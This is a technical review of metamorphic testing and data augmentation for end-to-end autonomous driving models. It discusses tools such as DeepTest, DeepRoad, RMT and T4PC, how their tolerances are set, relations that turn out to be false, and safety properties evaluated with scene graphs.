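# Metamorphic relations and property-preserving data augmentation for autonomous driving models

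## Driving models, missing correct answers and the idea of metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as correct outputs must. This required relationship is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a driving model's steering angle for a street scene should stay about the same when the picture becomes a little darker. Engineers can use such a relation to look for faults in a finished driving model and to make new training examples, including examples of situations that matter for safety but seldom occur in recorded driving.

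### Models that learn to drive from recordings

A perception-to-control model is a learned model, in practice a neural network, that maps sensor data to steering and acceleration, or to a short path that a separate controller follows. The sensor data are usually camera images, sometimes with lidar (distance measurements by laser), and often include the speed of the ego vehicle, the vehicle that the model drives. An early example is DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built at the chip maker NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It took the image from one front camera and output a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) used a network that took an image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn right at the next intersection".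 It output a steering angle and an acceleration, which was negative for braking or reversing.

Both groups trained their networks by imitation learning, that is, by fitting the model to what a human driver did. The training data are pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the driver took at that moment. The model is a function F with adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the θ that makes the sum

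Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how far the model's action lies from the driver's. For Codevilla and colleagues ℓ was the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. The method assumes that the observation determines the action. At a junction it doesn't, since the same view can precede a left turn or a right turn, and this is why they added the command as an input. The sum also has no term for traffic rules. If drivers stop at a stop sign in one frame out of ten thousand, that frame supplies one term out of ten thousand, and a model can do well on the total while handling the stop badly.

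Models from the last two years are larger and more varied, but the description still fits them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines an end-to-end driving model as a single network that maps raw or intermediate sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories. Some recent systems also use language. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites SimLingo, a camera-only system that aligns language with driving actions, and ORION, which generates actions under vision-language instruction.

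Some driving models still take speed as an input. The 2025 survey lists ego status (the vehicle's own state of motion, which normally includes its speed) as an input type alongside camera and lidar. BEV-Planner, one of the models it covers, predicts trajectories from a bird's-eye view of the scene combined with ego states. DAVE-2 had no speed input, and Codevilla and colleagues left speed out on their one-fifth-scale truck because the estimates were too noisy. A relation that changes the speed reading cannot be applied to models without this input. Models that have it risk the inertia problem, in which the model tends to keep a stopped vehicle stopped because low speed coincided with no acceleration in the training data.

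### Altered copies of old examples

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. A common alteration is a change in brightness. If the driver steered two degrees to the left in a frame, one can darken every pixel by the same amount and store the new image with the same steering label. Nobody has to label the copy by hand, because the road has not moved. Codevilla and colleagues randomly changed contrast, brightness and tone throughout training, added blur, noise and small blanked-out rectangles, and found augmentation crucial for good generalisation. They did not shift or rotate the images, because the correct control command changes with the view.

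Bojarski and colleagues shifted and rotated their training images and changed the steering labels to match. They worried that a network trained only on good driving would never learn to recover from a mistake and would slowly drift off the road. So they added views from off-centre positions and labelled each with the steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction within two seconds. The new views were approximate because the method treated everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorted cars, poles and buildings, though the team judged that it did little harm to training.

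The two cases differ only in what happens to the label. Every augmentation combines a change to the input with a rule for the output (formally, a pair of functions f and g), and the simplest rule is to keep the label.

### The oracle problem

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the trained model steers properly in fog. In software testing, a test oracle is any mechanism that decides whether an output is right. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), describes the oracle problem as the situation in which no such mechanism exists or using it would take too many resources. The human driver's steering angle can serve as a rough oracle for a frame from a recorded drive, but nobody has recorded the correct angle for a new image, whether it comes from an unfamiliar road or an image editor.

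Specifying the correct behaviour in advance does little to solve the problem of missing answers. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), who present *DeepTest*, a tool for testing steering networks, point out that writing a detailed specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. They add that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. A model that departs slightly from the recorded angle has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

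### Checking outputs against each other

Metamorphic testing began with *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The report proposed building new tests from the ones a program passes, which testers tended to set aside as uninformative. In one example, a search program has a bug that makes it skip an entry in a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, it correctly returns position 6. The neighbours 18 and 40 must then be at positions 5 and 7, and searching for them exposes the bug. In another example, a program looks for the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking the answer directly is hardly feasible, but if every connection runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x.

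*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives a simpler example, the sine function. For every angle x, sin(180° − x) = sin x. A tester runs a sine program on 57.3° and gets 0.8415. Without an oracle, there is no easy way to tell whether this is right. The tester then runs the program on 180° − 57.3° = 122.7° and gets 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal apart from rounding, but they are not, so the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the sine of either angle. Here 57.3° is the source input, and 122.7°, which the tester constructs from it, is the follow-up input.

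A metamorphic relation is generally defined as a necessary property of the function that the program is meant to compute, involving at least two inputs and their outputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still use this definition for systems very different from programs that compute sines in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. Because the property is necessary, a violation proves that something is wrong, but satisfying the relation proves rather little. For example, a program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x.

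Relations also vary a good deal in how much they detect. Chen and colleagues report on a faulty sine program that gave correct results at five angles whose sines are well known (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). They then used ten relations to build follow-up inputs from these angles. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x exposed the fault for two of the five starting angles. A more complicated identity with three angles exposed it for all five, and sin(x + 2π) = sin x exposed it for none.

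### One relation, two uses

Brightness augmentation and the brightness relation used in testing both assume that a modest change in lighting leaves the correct steering angle unchanged. Tian and colleagues used relations of this sort to test three networks that had placed well in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered recorded images with blur, rain, fog, brightness changes and small geometric shifts, looked for steering angles that changed more than they should, and counted thousands of erroneous behaviours. To train a network instead, a developer can label the same altered images with the recorded angles and add them to the training set.

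Metamorphic testing can in principle do without labels, since the tester can compare the model's outputs on the source and follow-up inputs. But training on augmented data needs a label for the source input, because the follow-up input's label is derived from it, and any error in the source label carries over.

Testing and training differ more seriously when the relation itself is false. In testing, a false relation produces false alarms, which a person can review and discard. Tian and colleagues ran into this with large rotations. When an image is rotated by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle depends on what the image contains, so they reported bugs only for changes such as rain, fog and small rotations, where the correct angle should barely change. Training has no such review unless someone adds one, so a false relation enters the data as incorrect labels, which the model fits as readily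 as correct ones. A relation used for training must therefore hold for the correct answers, and the fact that the current model satisfies it is not evidence that it does.

In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and made extra examples by rotating, shifting, scaling, mirroring and elastically distorting the originals. They mirrored only the digits 0, 1 and 8 because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, although a mirrored photograph of a lion still shows a lion.

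In their comparison, they kept the size of the training set fixed by replacing some originals with transformed copies of others, so that the second network did not simply have more data. For each of the five relations, the network trained with transformed examples was more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But they report significance levels rather than accuracies, and for only one combination of training-set size and share of transformed examples per relation, with the share ranging from 3 to 25 per cent. The result suggests that true relations can help a classifier in some settings, but the size of the gain is unknown.

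Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues used such a relation for training in *T4PC*, a 2025 training framework. They trained a model to obey stop signs by changing the speed input in existing examples and keeping the control output the same. It is much less obvious that this relation holds for correct driving than that the one for brightness does, because the right amount of braking generally depends on the car's speed.

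### Robustness, and two ways of measuring it

Papers in this area often claim that augmentation makes a model more robust. Robustness here means how well a model maintains correct behaviour under a stated kind of input change, so the claim is meaningless until someone specifies the kind. A model that drives correctly in darkness may fail in rain, and its performance in those conditions tells us little about how it handles altered speed readings. Consistent output isn't enough either, because a model that always steers straight ahead gives the same output at every brightness but leaves the road at bends.

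There are two basic ways to measure how well a model drives. An open-loop test feeds the model recorded frames and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs don't affect which frame comes next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a road or in a simulator, so its outputs change what it receives next. Software engineers also use the terms offline and online testing, as in the title of *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

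A small error can have much worse consequences in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop test. If a model holds the car one degree off the direction of the lane, the error stays small in an open-loop test because each new frame comes from a car in the right place. In a closed-loop test at 50 kilometres per hour, the car moves about a metre sideways every four seconds, and the camera soon shows a view that may not resemble anything in the training data.

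Bojarski and colleagues tested DAVE-2 in a closed loop using recorded video. Their simulator applied DAVE-2's steering command to a model of the vehicle's motion, calculated the car's new position, and warped the next recorded frame to match it. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded one human intervention and put the car back. Each intervention counted as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 per cent autonomy. This method suits lane keeping but would not suit a test of stopping, because DAVE-2 controlled only the steering and the other traffic in the video could not react to the car. At a stop sign the model also has to control speed, and if speed is one of its inputs, each braking command changes the next speed input as well as the next image.

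## What a metamorphic relation states about a driving model

Suppose a controller h drives correctly, and for a camera image x it outputs the steering angle h(x). An engineer alters the image with a function f, for instance by darkening every pixel, and needs to know what a correct controller would do with the result. A metamorphic transformation supplies the answer through a second function, g, which converts the old output into the new one. The pair (f, g) is valid if every correct controller satisfies

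h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every input x to which the transformation applies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, define relations in this form for testing steering networks in snow and rain, and they illustrate it with the sine function. In sin(−x) = −sin(x), both f and g reverse a sign. In sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), f adds a full turn and g changes nothing. The equation describes the ideal function. To test an actual model F, the tester puts F in the place of h and looks for inputs where the two sides differ.

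Unlike an input to the sine function, a street scene usually has a range of acceptable outputs, so the equation is too strict for driving. Suppose that any steering angle from 1° to 3° to the left keeps the car safely in its lane, at both noon and dusk. A controller that picks 1.5° for the noon image and 2.5° for the dusk image violates the equation, though both angles are acceptable. A weaker statement is still true: if y is acceptable for x, then g(y) is acceptable for f(x). That is enough for training, because a training example only needs an acceptable label. A tester who compares two outputs must also allow them to differ by the width of the range, here 2°, since both can still be correct.

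### Four forms of relation

Testers therefore use looser requirements as well as exact equality. In the table, y is the output for the source input and y′ is the output for the follow-up input.

| Form | Requirement on y′ | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | y′ = g(y) | Dimming the image leaves the steering angle unchanged |
| Equality within a tolerance | y′ lies between g(y) − ε and g(y) + ε | In snow, the steering angle stays within 10° of its old value |
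| Direction | y′ < y | In rain, the car drives slower |
| Interval | y′ ≤ 0.7y | When a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car loses at least 30 per cent of its speed |

The form of a relation determines whether it gives the altered image a label for training. An equality gives the label g(y), and so does an equality with a tolerance, since g(y) lies in the middle of the permitted range. A direction gives no label, because if the recorded speed was 50 km/h, "slower in rain" permits 49 km/h and 20 km/h equally. An interval narrows the choice but still leaves a range. An interval also need not depend on the source output. For example, "close to a stop sign, brake at least this hard" limits the model's output for a single input.

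### When the correct output has to change

For blur, fog and changes of brightness, g is the identity, so it returns the old output unchanged. Mirroring an image from left to right turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand bend, so g must reverse the sign of the steering angle. If the driver steered 4° to the left, the label for the mirrored image is 4° to the right. If the model also takes a navigation command, f must swap "turn left" and "turn right". Even then, the pair is valid only in some places. A mirrored photograph of a two-way street in France shows traffic on the left, so a model trained on it may learn to drive on the wrong side.

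For the off-centre views that Bojarski and colleagues made for DAVE-2, g must depend on how far f moved the camera. Two extra cameras behind the windscreen recorded views from the left and the right. The team computed views for the other shifts and all rotations from the nearest camera's image. They drew the sizes of these shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers.

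A rough calculation shows that the correction to the label depends on the car's speed, which DAVE-2 did not receive as an input. DAVE-2's output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres and left turns are negative. On a straight road the recorded label is 0. Suppose f moves the view half a metre to the right and the car travels at 10 metres per second. The car has two seconds to return, so it travels 20 metres. If it curves left for 10 metres and right for the next 10, the required curvature is 0.5/10² = 0.005, a radius of 200 metres, so the new label is −0.005. At 20 metres per second the car travels 40 metres, and the new label is −0.00125, a radius of 800 metres. The two-arc path is a simplification, but any path that takes two seconds has this dependence on speed.

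### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. Among all changes δ below some size, the attacker looks for the one that moves F(x + δ) furthest from F(x). The attack also assumes that the correct output stays the same, so one can describe it as a metamorphic relation in which f adds a little noise and g is the identity, combined with a search for the worst noise.

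Most metamorphic tests of driving models use a different kind of f. The tester chooses a change because it happens on real roads, and the change can be large. Turning day into night, for example, alters nearly every pixel. The correct output may also change. Tian and colleagues contrast their search for realistic conditions with attacks that add minimal noise. The two approaches overlap, however, because their tool, DeepTest, also used the network's internal activity to choose tests. It kept combinations of alterations that activated neurons earlier tests had left inactive. Still, the two kinds of test measure robustness to different things. A network that steers well in every rainy image may fail when an attacker adds the right noise, and resistance to such noise is no evidence that the network can drive in rain.

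### How DeepTest set its tolerance

Tian and colleagues saw that exact equality would flag many harmless variations in steering. They replaced it with the condition

(aᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ λE,

where aᵢ is the human driver's angle for original image i, tᵢ is the model's angle for the altered copy, and E is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. The reasoning is that a model which is normally off by some amount may be off by a similar amount on the altered image without anything new having gone wrong.

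The condition compares the model's output for the altered image with the human's steering angle, not with its output for the original image. It therefore needs a label for every source image, which metamorphic testing generally does not. It can also flag a model that gives the same output for both images. For example, if the human steered 6° and the model outputs 0° both times, the model may violate the condition.

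For example, if a model has a mean squared error of 4 square degrees, it is typically about 2° off, and the permitted deviation is √(4λ) degrees.

| Altered image | Deviation from the human's angle | Dangerous? | λ = 1 (limit 2.0°) | λ = 5 (limit 4.5°) | λ = 10 (limit 6.3°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1.0° | no | passes | passes | passes |
| Very wide lane | 2.5° | no | false alarm | passes | passes |
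| Narrow bridge | 3.0° | yes | fault found | fault missed | fault missed |
| Empty car park | 3.5° | no | false alarm | passes | passes |
| Sharp bend | 5.0° | yes | fault found | fault found | fault missed |
| Oncoming lorry | 9.0° | yes | fault found | fault found | fault found |

The tight limit produces two false alarms, and the loose one misses two faults. No value of λ sorts all six images correctly, because the dangerous 3° deviation on the bridge lies between two harmless ones. The limit also grows with the model's error. A model with a mean squared error of 16 would have a limit of 8.9° at λ = 5, and the fault on the bend would go undetected. The test is therefore easier for a less accurate model, which makes it hard to compare two models by their number of violations.

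In the real experiments, the number of violations depended heavily on λ. For artificial fog, Tian and colleagues counted 9,018 violations at λ = 1, 4,448 at λ = 5 and 2,801 at λ = 10. For rain, they counted 6,133, 741 and 63 at the same values of λ. Their headline total of 6,339 erroneous behaviours covers three networks at λ = 5, but almost two-thirds of it comes from the network Rambo in fog.

The researchers reviewed these 6,339 cases and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. They call this check subjective and approximate, and it did not cover faults the test missed. The low rate is less surprising given how much deviation the test allowed. The networks output the steering angle as a fraction of a 25° maximum, and their mean squared errors were between 0.05 and 0.10. Taken at face value, an error of 0.06 with λ = 5 allows a deviation of √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14°.

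For single alterations such as blurring or rotation, Tian and colleagues counted violations only where the model's mean squared error under that alteration stayed close to its error on the original images, within 0.03 in the headline count. This filter excludes large rotations, which change the correct steering angle. It can also exclude real failures. If a network steers badly in all strongly brightened images, its error under strong brightening rises, and those failures are not counted.

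### Generated snow and rain

A violation counts against a model only if the altered image resembles something a camera could record. Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest imitated rain by drawing lines across the picture, so nobody could tell whether the network or the test was at fault. For DeepRoad, they used a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They trained it on sunny driving footage and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos, without needing pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather.

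They then ran three steering networks from the Udacity competition on each sunny frame and its snowy or rainy version, and counted the pairs whose steering angles differed by more than a fixed bound. This comparison needs no human labels.

| Network | Snow, bound 10° | Snow, bound 40° | Rain, bound 10° | Rain, bound 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
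| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's count in rain does not change when the bound quadruples. This suggests that its output broke down completely on these images, rather than being somewhat too sensitive to rain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn did badly because it kept no memory of earlier frames. Artefacts in the generated images could also be responsible, and the team checked the realism of the images only by eye. Rwightman's steering changed least, although it had ranked below the other two in the competition, which measured accuracy on ordinary footage.

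### Writing relations as traffic rules

DeepTest and DeepRoad both test whether steering stays the same, using relations built into the program. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes RMT, which lets testers write a relation as an English if-then sentence. One example begins "If a pedestrian appears on the roadside" and requires the car to slow down by at least 30 per cent.

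In the sentence's if-clause, RMT matches the nouns with a list of things found in traffic scenes and the verb with one of three operations: add, remove or replace. "Appears" is closest to "add", so f adds a pedestrian at the roadside. In the then-clause, RMT looks for a direction, a modifier such as "at least", and a number. The result is (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 30%, where x₁ is the speed predicted from the original image and x₂ is the speed predicted from the altered one.

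RMT adds a pedestrian by pasting in a cut-out from another photograph. To position the cut-out, it uses a map that labels every pixel as road, sky, building and so on, and shifts the cut-out sideways until its lower corner leaves the road. One generative network removes lane lines or turns buildings into trees, and another turns day into night. A filter discards unsuitable images, such as those where something already occupies the new object's place.

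Deng and colleagues tested seven rules on three networks that predicted speed or steering from single images. They made 3,846 altered images from 942 test images. The table gives the percentage of image pairs that violated each rule.

| Change to the scene | Required response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55.3 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Speed-limit sign at the roadside | Slow down | 57.4 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
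| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down at least 30% | 97.9 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Pedestrian at the roadside, then closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71.3 | 34.3 | 22.1 |
| Lane lines removed | Keep the steering angle | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Keep the steering angle | 1.5 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Day changed to night | Slow down | 93.1 | 29.0 | 24.0 |

The three networks had nearly the same average error on unaltered images, but testing them against the rules revealed differences between them. For instance, VGG16's steering depended on the buildings beside the road.

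The speed results are harder to interpret. Under the plain "slow down" rule, any decrease in speed counts as compliance. A network that reacted only to stray changes in the pixels, and not to the pedestrian, would comply about half the time, and Epoch complied at roughly that rate. When the researchers required a reduction of at least 10 per cent, ResNet101's violation rate for the pedestrian rule rose from 12.8 to 88.9 per cent, because most of its apparently correct responses were smaller than that. A traffic rule that tells drivers to slow down for pedestrians does not say by how much, so the number of faults depends largely on the threshold the tester chooses.

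Deng and colleagues also asked people whether the violations were real errors. They recruited 64 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, excluded those with less than a year of driving experience, and had the rest rate 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters found most of the altered images fairly realistic, with mean scores of about 6 for added objects and 4.7 for buildings turned into trees.

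The study supports the realism of the images better than it supports the claim that a violation is a driving error. The paper concludes that raters consistently saw violations as potential errors, but for most rules the median rating of the flagged predictions was 6, meaning that raters found them reasonable. Ratings were lower only for the rules about trees and night, with averages of 4 and 5. The sample also contained few violations, about 5 per cent of the pairs for the pedestrian rules, and the researchers name this imbalance as a limitation.

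### Combining relations

Testers can apply one transformation after another. If (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂) are both valid, then

h(f₂(f₁(x))) = g₂(h(f₁(x))) = g₂(g₁(h(x))),

provided that f₁(x) is still an input to which the second transformation applies. Tolerances add up: if fog and dusk may each change the steering angle by 1°, foggy dusk may change it by 2°. Directions only combine when they agree. Adding rain and adding a pedestrian both call for a lower speed, but adding rain and removing a pedestrian leaves the correct change unknown.

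Combining changes doesn't necessarily expose more faults. When Deng and colleagues removed the lane lines and replaced the buildings in the same image, VGG16 violated the steering rule in 42.9 per cent of pairs, hardly more than when they replaced only the buildings. The other two networks had no violations with the combined change.

A search can look for combinations of changes that cause violations. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, collected 13 relations from earlier papers and grouped them by the output they require. Five relations, including those for night, rain and a vehicle ahead, require the speed to fall by at least 20 per cent. The other eight require the steering angle to stay within one degree. Their evolutionary search develops traffic scenarios and sequences of changes as two separate populations,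 pairs them, and favours the pairs with the most severe violations. The 20 per cent requirement is lenient for combined changes, since two successive reductions of 20 per cent would leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the original speed.

Their tests ran in a closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA, with Interfuser, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar. Each test drive produces a curve of speed or steering over time. The researchers align the curves from the original and changed drives so that a slightly earlier or later stop doesn't count as a difference. They compare the curves only during the period in which the change should affect the driving, because a pedestrian who is still far away, for example, does not yet require the car to slow down.

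Each search was limited to 200 simulations. With moderate thresholds for how severe and how distinct a violation had to be, the method found an average of 3.8 violations in the speed group, compared with 2.1 for random search and 1.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. Across all thresholds, it found 87 per cent more violations than random search, although the simpler methods did better at finding mild violations that were very different from one another. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that experts judged most of the violations to be real safety risks.

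### Models that take instructions

Vision-language-action models turn images and a written instruction into movements, so testers can alter the instruction as well as the images. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on simulated robot arms rather than cars. It compared two paths of the robot's hand using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

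The study used five relations. Replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an irrelevant object, or changing the lighting should leave the path within a tolerance of the original. Changing "pick the apple" to "don't pick the apple" should move the path by at least a minimum distance. Moving the apple should change the path roughly in proportion to the move, between a lower and an upper bound. The synonym test could also apply to a driving model that accepts spoken or written instructions.

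The team started from 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task and made five follow-up runs from each, for a total of 9,320. The simulator also checked whether the robot completed the task in each follow-up run, and recorded 4,295 failures. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Distance threshold | Follow-up runs that violated a relation | Task failures among these runs |
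|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77% of all runs) | 3,655 (85% of all task failures) |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 2,519 (59%) |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 1,418 (33%) |

Valle and colleagues set the thresholds near the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of the distances in a preliminary analysis. That choice largely determines the share of violations in the middle column. Flagging 77 per cent of the runs at random would catch about 77 per cent of the task failures, so catching 85 per cent is a modest improvement.

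Two experts described a sample of 192 failures, half found by the task check and half by the metamorphic relations. The task check mostly found unfinished tasks, while the relations often exposed collisions, unstable movements and needless detours, including some in runs where the robot completed its task. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. The team placed this object 10 centimetres from the target, and it is debatable whether an arm may reasonably swing around something that close.

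### Relations that are false

Every relation is a person's claim about correct behaviour, and the claim can be wrong. The rule that a car should slow down when a speed-limit sign appears is false for a car already below the limit. The rule that it should drive slower at night fails when the car is already stopped at a red light. One of the 13 relations that Yousefizadeh and colleagues collected requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle changes size, but a car that steers around the obstacle has to swerve further if the obstacle is wider. Another requires unchanged steering when the car's own speed changes. This relation is close to the one behind T4PC and needs to be examined separately.

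A tolerance helps when a relation is nearly right, but not when it is plainly wrong. If the larger obstacle requires 8° more steering, a tolerance of 1° flags the correct response as a fault, and a tolerance of 10° passes a model that fails to react.

People can review the violations, as they did in three of these studies. Expert review is stronger evidence than the developers' own inspection or crowd workers' ratings, but reviewing only flagged cases can reveal false alarms, not missed faults. Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that relations need not be complete or perfect to reveal bad behaviour, and that experts can improve them over time. This is a fair defence of using them in testing, but not in training, where a false relation produces wrong labels.

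The remaining remedy is to restrict the inputs to which the relation applies. The speed-limit rule is much easier to defend if it applies only when the car is driving faster than the number on the sign. The tester then has to know the car's speed and the number on the sign for every source input.

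## Safety properties and the inputs to which they apply

A speed-limit rule that applies only to cars above the limit has two parts, a situation and a requirement. A rule of this form is a property, written

P(x) ⇒ Q(y),

where x is the model's input and y is its output. The precondition P describes the situation in which the rule applies, and the postcondition Q describes the outputs that the rule then allows. A property, unlike a metamorphic relation, concerns a single input.

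T4PC, the framework Toledo and colleagues used to teach a model to obey stop signs, trains driving models to satisfy safety properties. It prepares the training data, then trains the model with an added penalty for violating these properties. The team took eight properties from Virginia's driving code. Acceleration ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1, and a steering value of 0.07 is about 5° to the right.

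| Rule | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Something is within 10 m in front, in the same lane | Acceleration ≤ −0.25 |
| Red light | The light for the car's lane is red or yellow | Acceleration ≤ −0.25 |
| Clear road | Nothing within 25 m in front in the lane, no red or yellow light, no stop sign | Acceleration ≥ 0.25 |
| Green light | The light is green and nothing is within 10 m in front in the lane | Acceleration ≥ 0.25 |
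| Right edge | The car is in the rightmost lane, outside a junction | Steering < 0.07 |
| Left edge | The car is in the leftmost lane, outside a junction | Steering > −0.07 |
| Stop sign, moving | Speed is at least 0.1 m/s and a stop sign applies within 10 m | Acceleration ≤ −1 |
| Stop sign, stopped | Speed is below 0.1 m/s, a stop sign applies within 10 m, nothing is within 7 m in front in the lane | Acceleration ≥ 0.75 |

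These are crude versions of the legal rules. The clear-road precondition does not include speed, so the rule requires a car driving at the speed limit to accelerate. The two driving systems that the team later fine-tuned cannot output an acceleration above 0.75, so each stop-sign rule permits only one value, either full braking or full acceleration.

The legal rule for stop signs is to stop and then continue, so the right action depends on whether the car has already stopped. T4PC cannot express this, because it judges one input and one output at a time. The two stop-sign rules use speed in place of a record of whether the car has stopped. Taken literally, they require a car that has just set off to brake again as soon as it exceeds 0.1 m/s, if the sign still applies. Temporal logic avoids this problem because it can refer to earlier and later moments. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral dissertation,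 reports that a rule language with temporal logic captures 76 per cent of the rules in the Virginia code. T4PC can directly use only rules that concern a single moment.

### Rules that hold because they do not apply

An "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car on an empty motorway satisfies the stop-sign rules whatever it does. The situations to which these rules apply are rare. In the data for TCP, an existing driving model that receives a camera image, the car's speed and a target point on the route, only 913 of 206,268 training frames met the precondition of the rule for a moving car at a stop sign. A model that ignored stop signs would still satisfy that rule on at least 99.56 per cent of the frames.

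A tester can avoid this misleading score by counting only the frames in which the precondition holds. But a random sample of 1,000 frames would contain only four or five such frames, too few to estimate how often the model fails on them.

The shortage also affects training. The penalty for breaking the rule is zero in any frame without a moving car at a stop sign, so the model learns nothing about the rule from those frames. Toledo and colleagues trained TCP on batches of 256 frames. At a rate of 0.44 per cent, about a third of randomly drawn batches would contain no relevant frames. The model could also fit the few relevant frames by memorising particular junctions instead of learning to recognise the sign.

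### Keeping the label, keeping the rule and making it apply

Augmentation can supply more relevant frames, but a transformation can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It may leave the correct output unchanged. It may preserve a property, so that an example that satisfied the rule before the change still satisfies it afterwards. Or it may make a precondition true, so that a rule begins to apply. The table shows how these effects differ for the rule that a moving car must brake fully within 10 metres of a stop sign.

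| Change to the example | Correct output unchanged? | Rule satisfied afterwards? | Precondition newly true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken a frame in which the car brakes fully for the sign | yes | yes | no, it was true already |
| Erase the sign and keep the full-braking label | no | yes | no |
| Insert a sign 8 m ahead of a cruising car and keep its label | no | no | yes |
| Insert the same sign and change the label to full braking | no | yes | yes |
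| Raise the speed reading of a car held at the sign from 0 to 0.5 m/s and keep the full-braking label | depends on the case | yes | yes |

Checking that an altered example satisfies the property isn't enough. With the sign erased, the example satisfies the rule only because the rule no longer applies, and it teaches the model to brake for no reason. Property-based augmentation needs a transformation that makes the precondition true and a label that is right for the new situation. That label must satisfy the postcondition, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

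### From an image to a scene graph

A program needs a description of the scene to evaluate a precondition. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, point out that driving rules are about vehicles, pedestrians and intersections, but the car receives raw sensor data. T4PC builds on their solution, which converts each input into a scene graph. Each object is a point in the graph, and labelled links show how the objects are related. The graph only has to include the kinds of objects and relations that appear in the chosen properties.

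Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting behind car A at a red light, and car B is coming the other way. The graph contains these facts:

- The ego vehicle and car A are on lane 1, and car B is on lane 2.
- A traffic light controls lane 1, and its colour is red.
- Cars A and B are both in front of the ego vehicle and within 10 metres of it.

To evaluate the red-light precondition, the program starts at the ego vehicle, finds the light that controls its lane and reads its colour. The colour is red, so the precondition is true.

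The vehicle-ahead precondition is true when at least one object belongs to three sets: objects within 10 metres, objects in the same lane as the ego vehicle, and objects in front of it. Cars A and B are both within 10 metres and in front. To find the objects in the same lane, the program goes from the ego vehicle to lane 1 and then back to everything on that lane, which gives car A and the ego vehicle itself. Only car A belongs to all three sets, so the precondition is true. If car A drove away, the precondition would become false even if car B were still within 10 metres.

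The program then checks the recorded label. An acceleration of −0.6 meets both postconditions, which require −0.25 or less. For every example and every property, T4PC stores one truth value for the precondition and another for the postcondition. If the precondition is true and the postcondition is false, the label violates the property, as when a driver accelerates at a red light. T4PC keeps the example but ignores its label during training.

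### Choosing which examples to alter

When too small a share of the examples meets a precondition, T4PC makes new ones. To disturb the dataset as little as possible, it starts from the examples that come closest to meeting the precondition. The distance of an example x is

d(x) = min ‖α(x) − α(x′)‖,

where α(x) is the scene graph of x, and the minimum is over all examples x′ in the dataset that meet the precondition. T4PC ranks the examples by d and alters the closest ones, as many as it needs.

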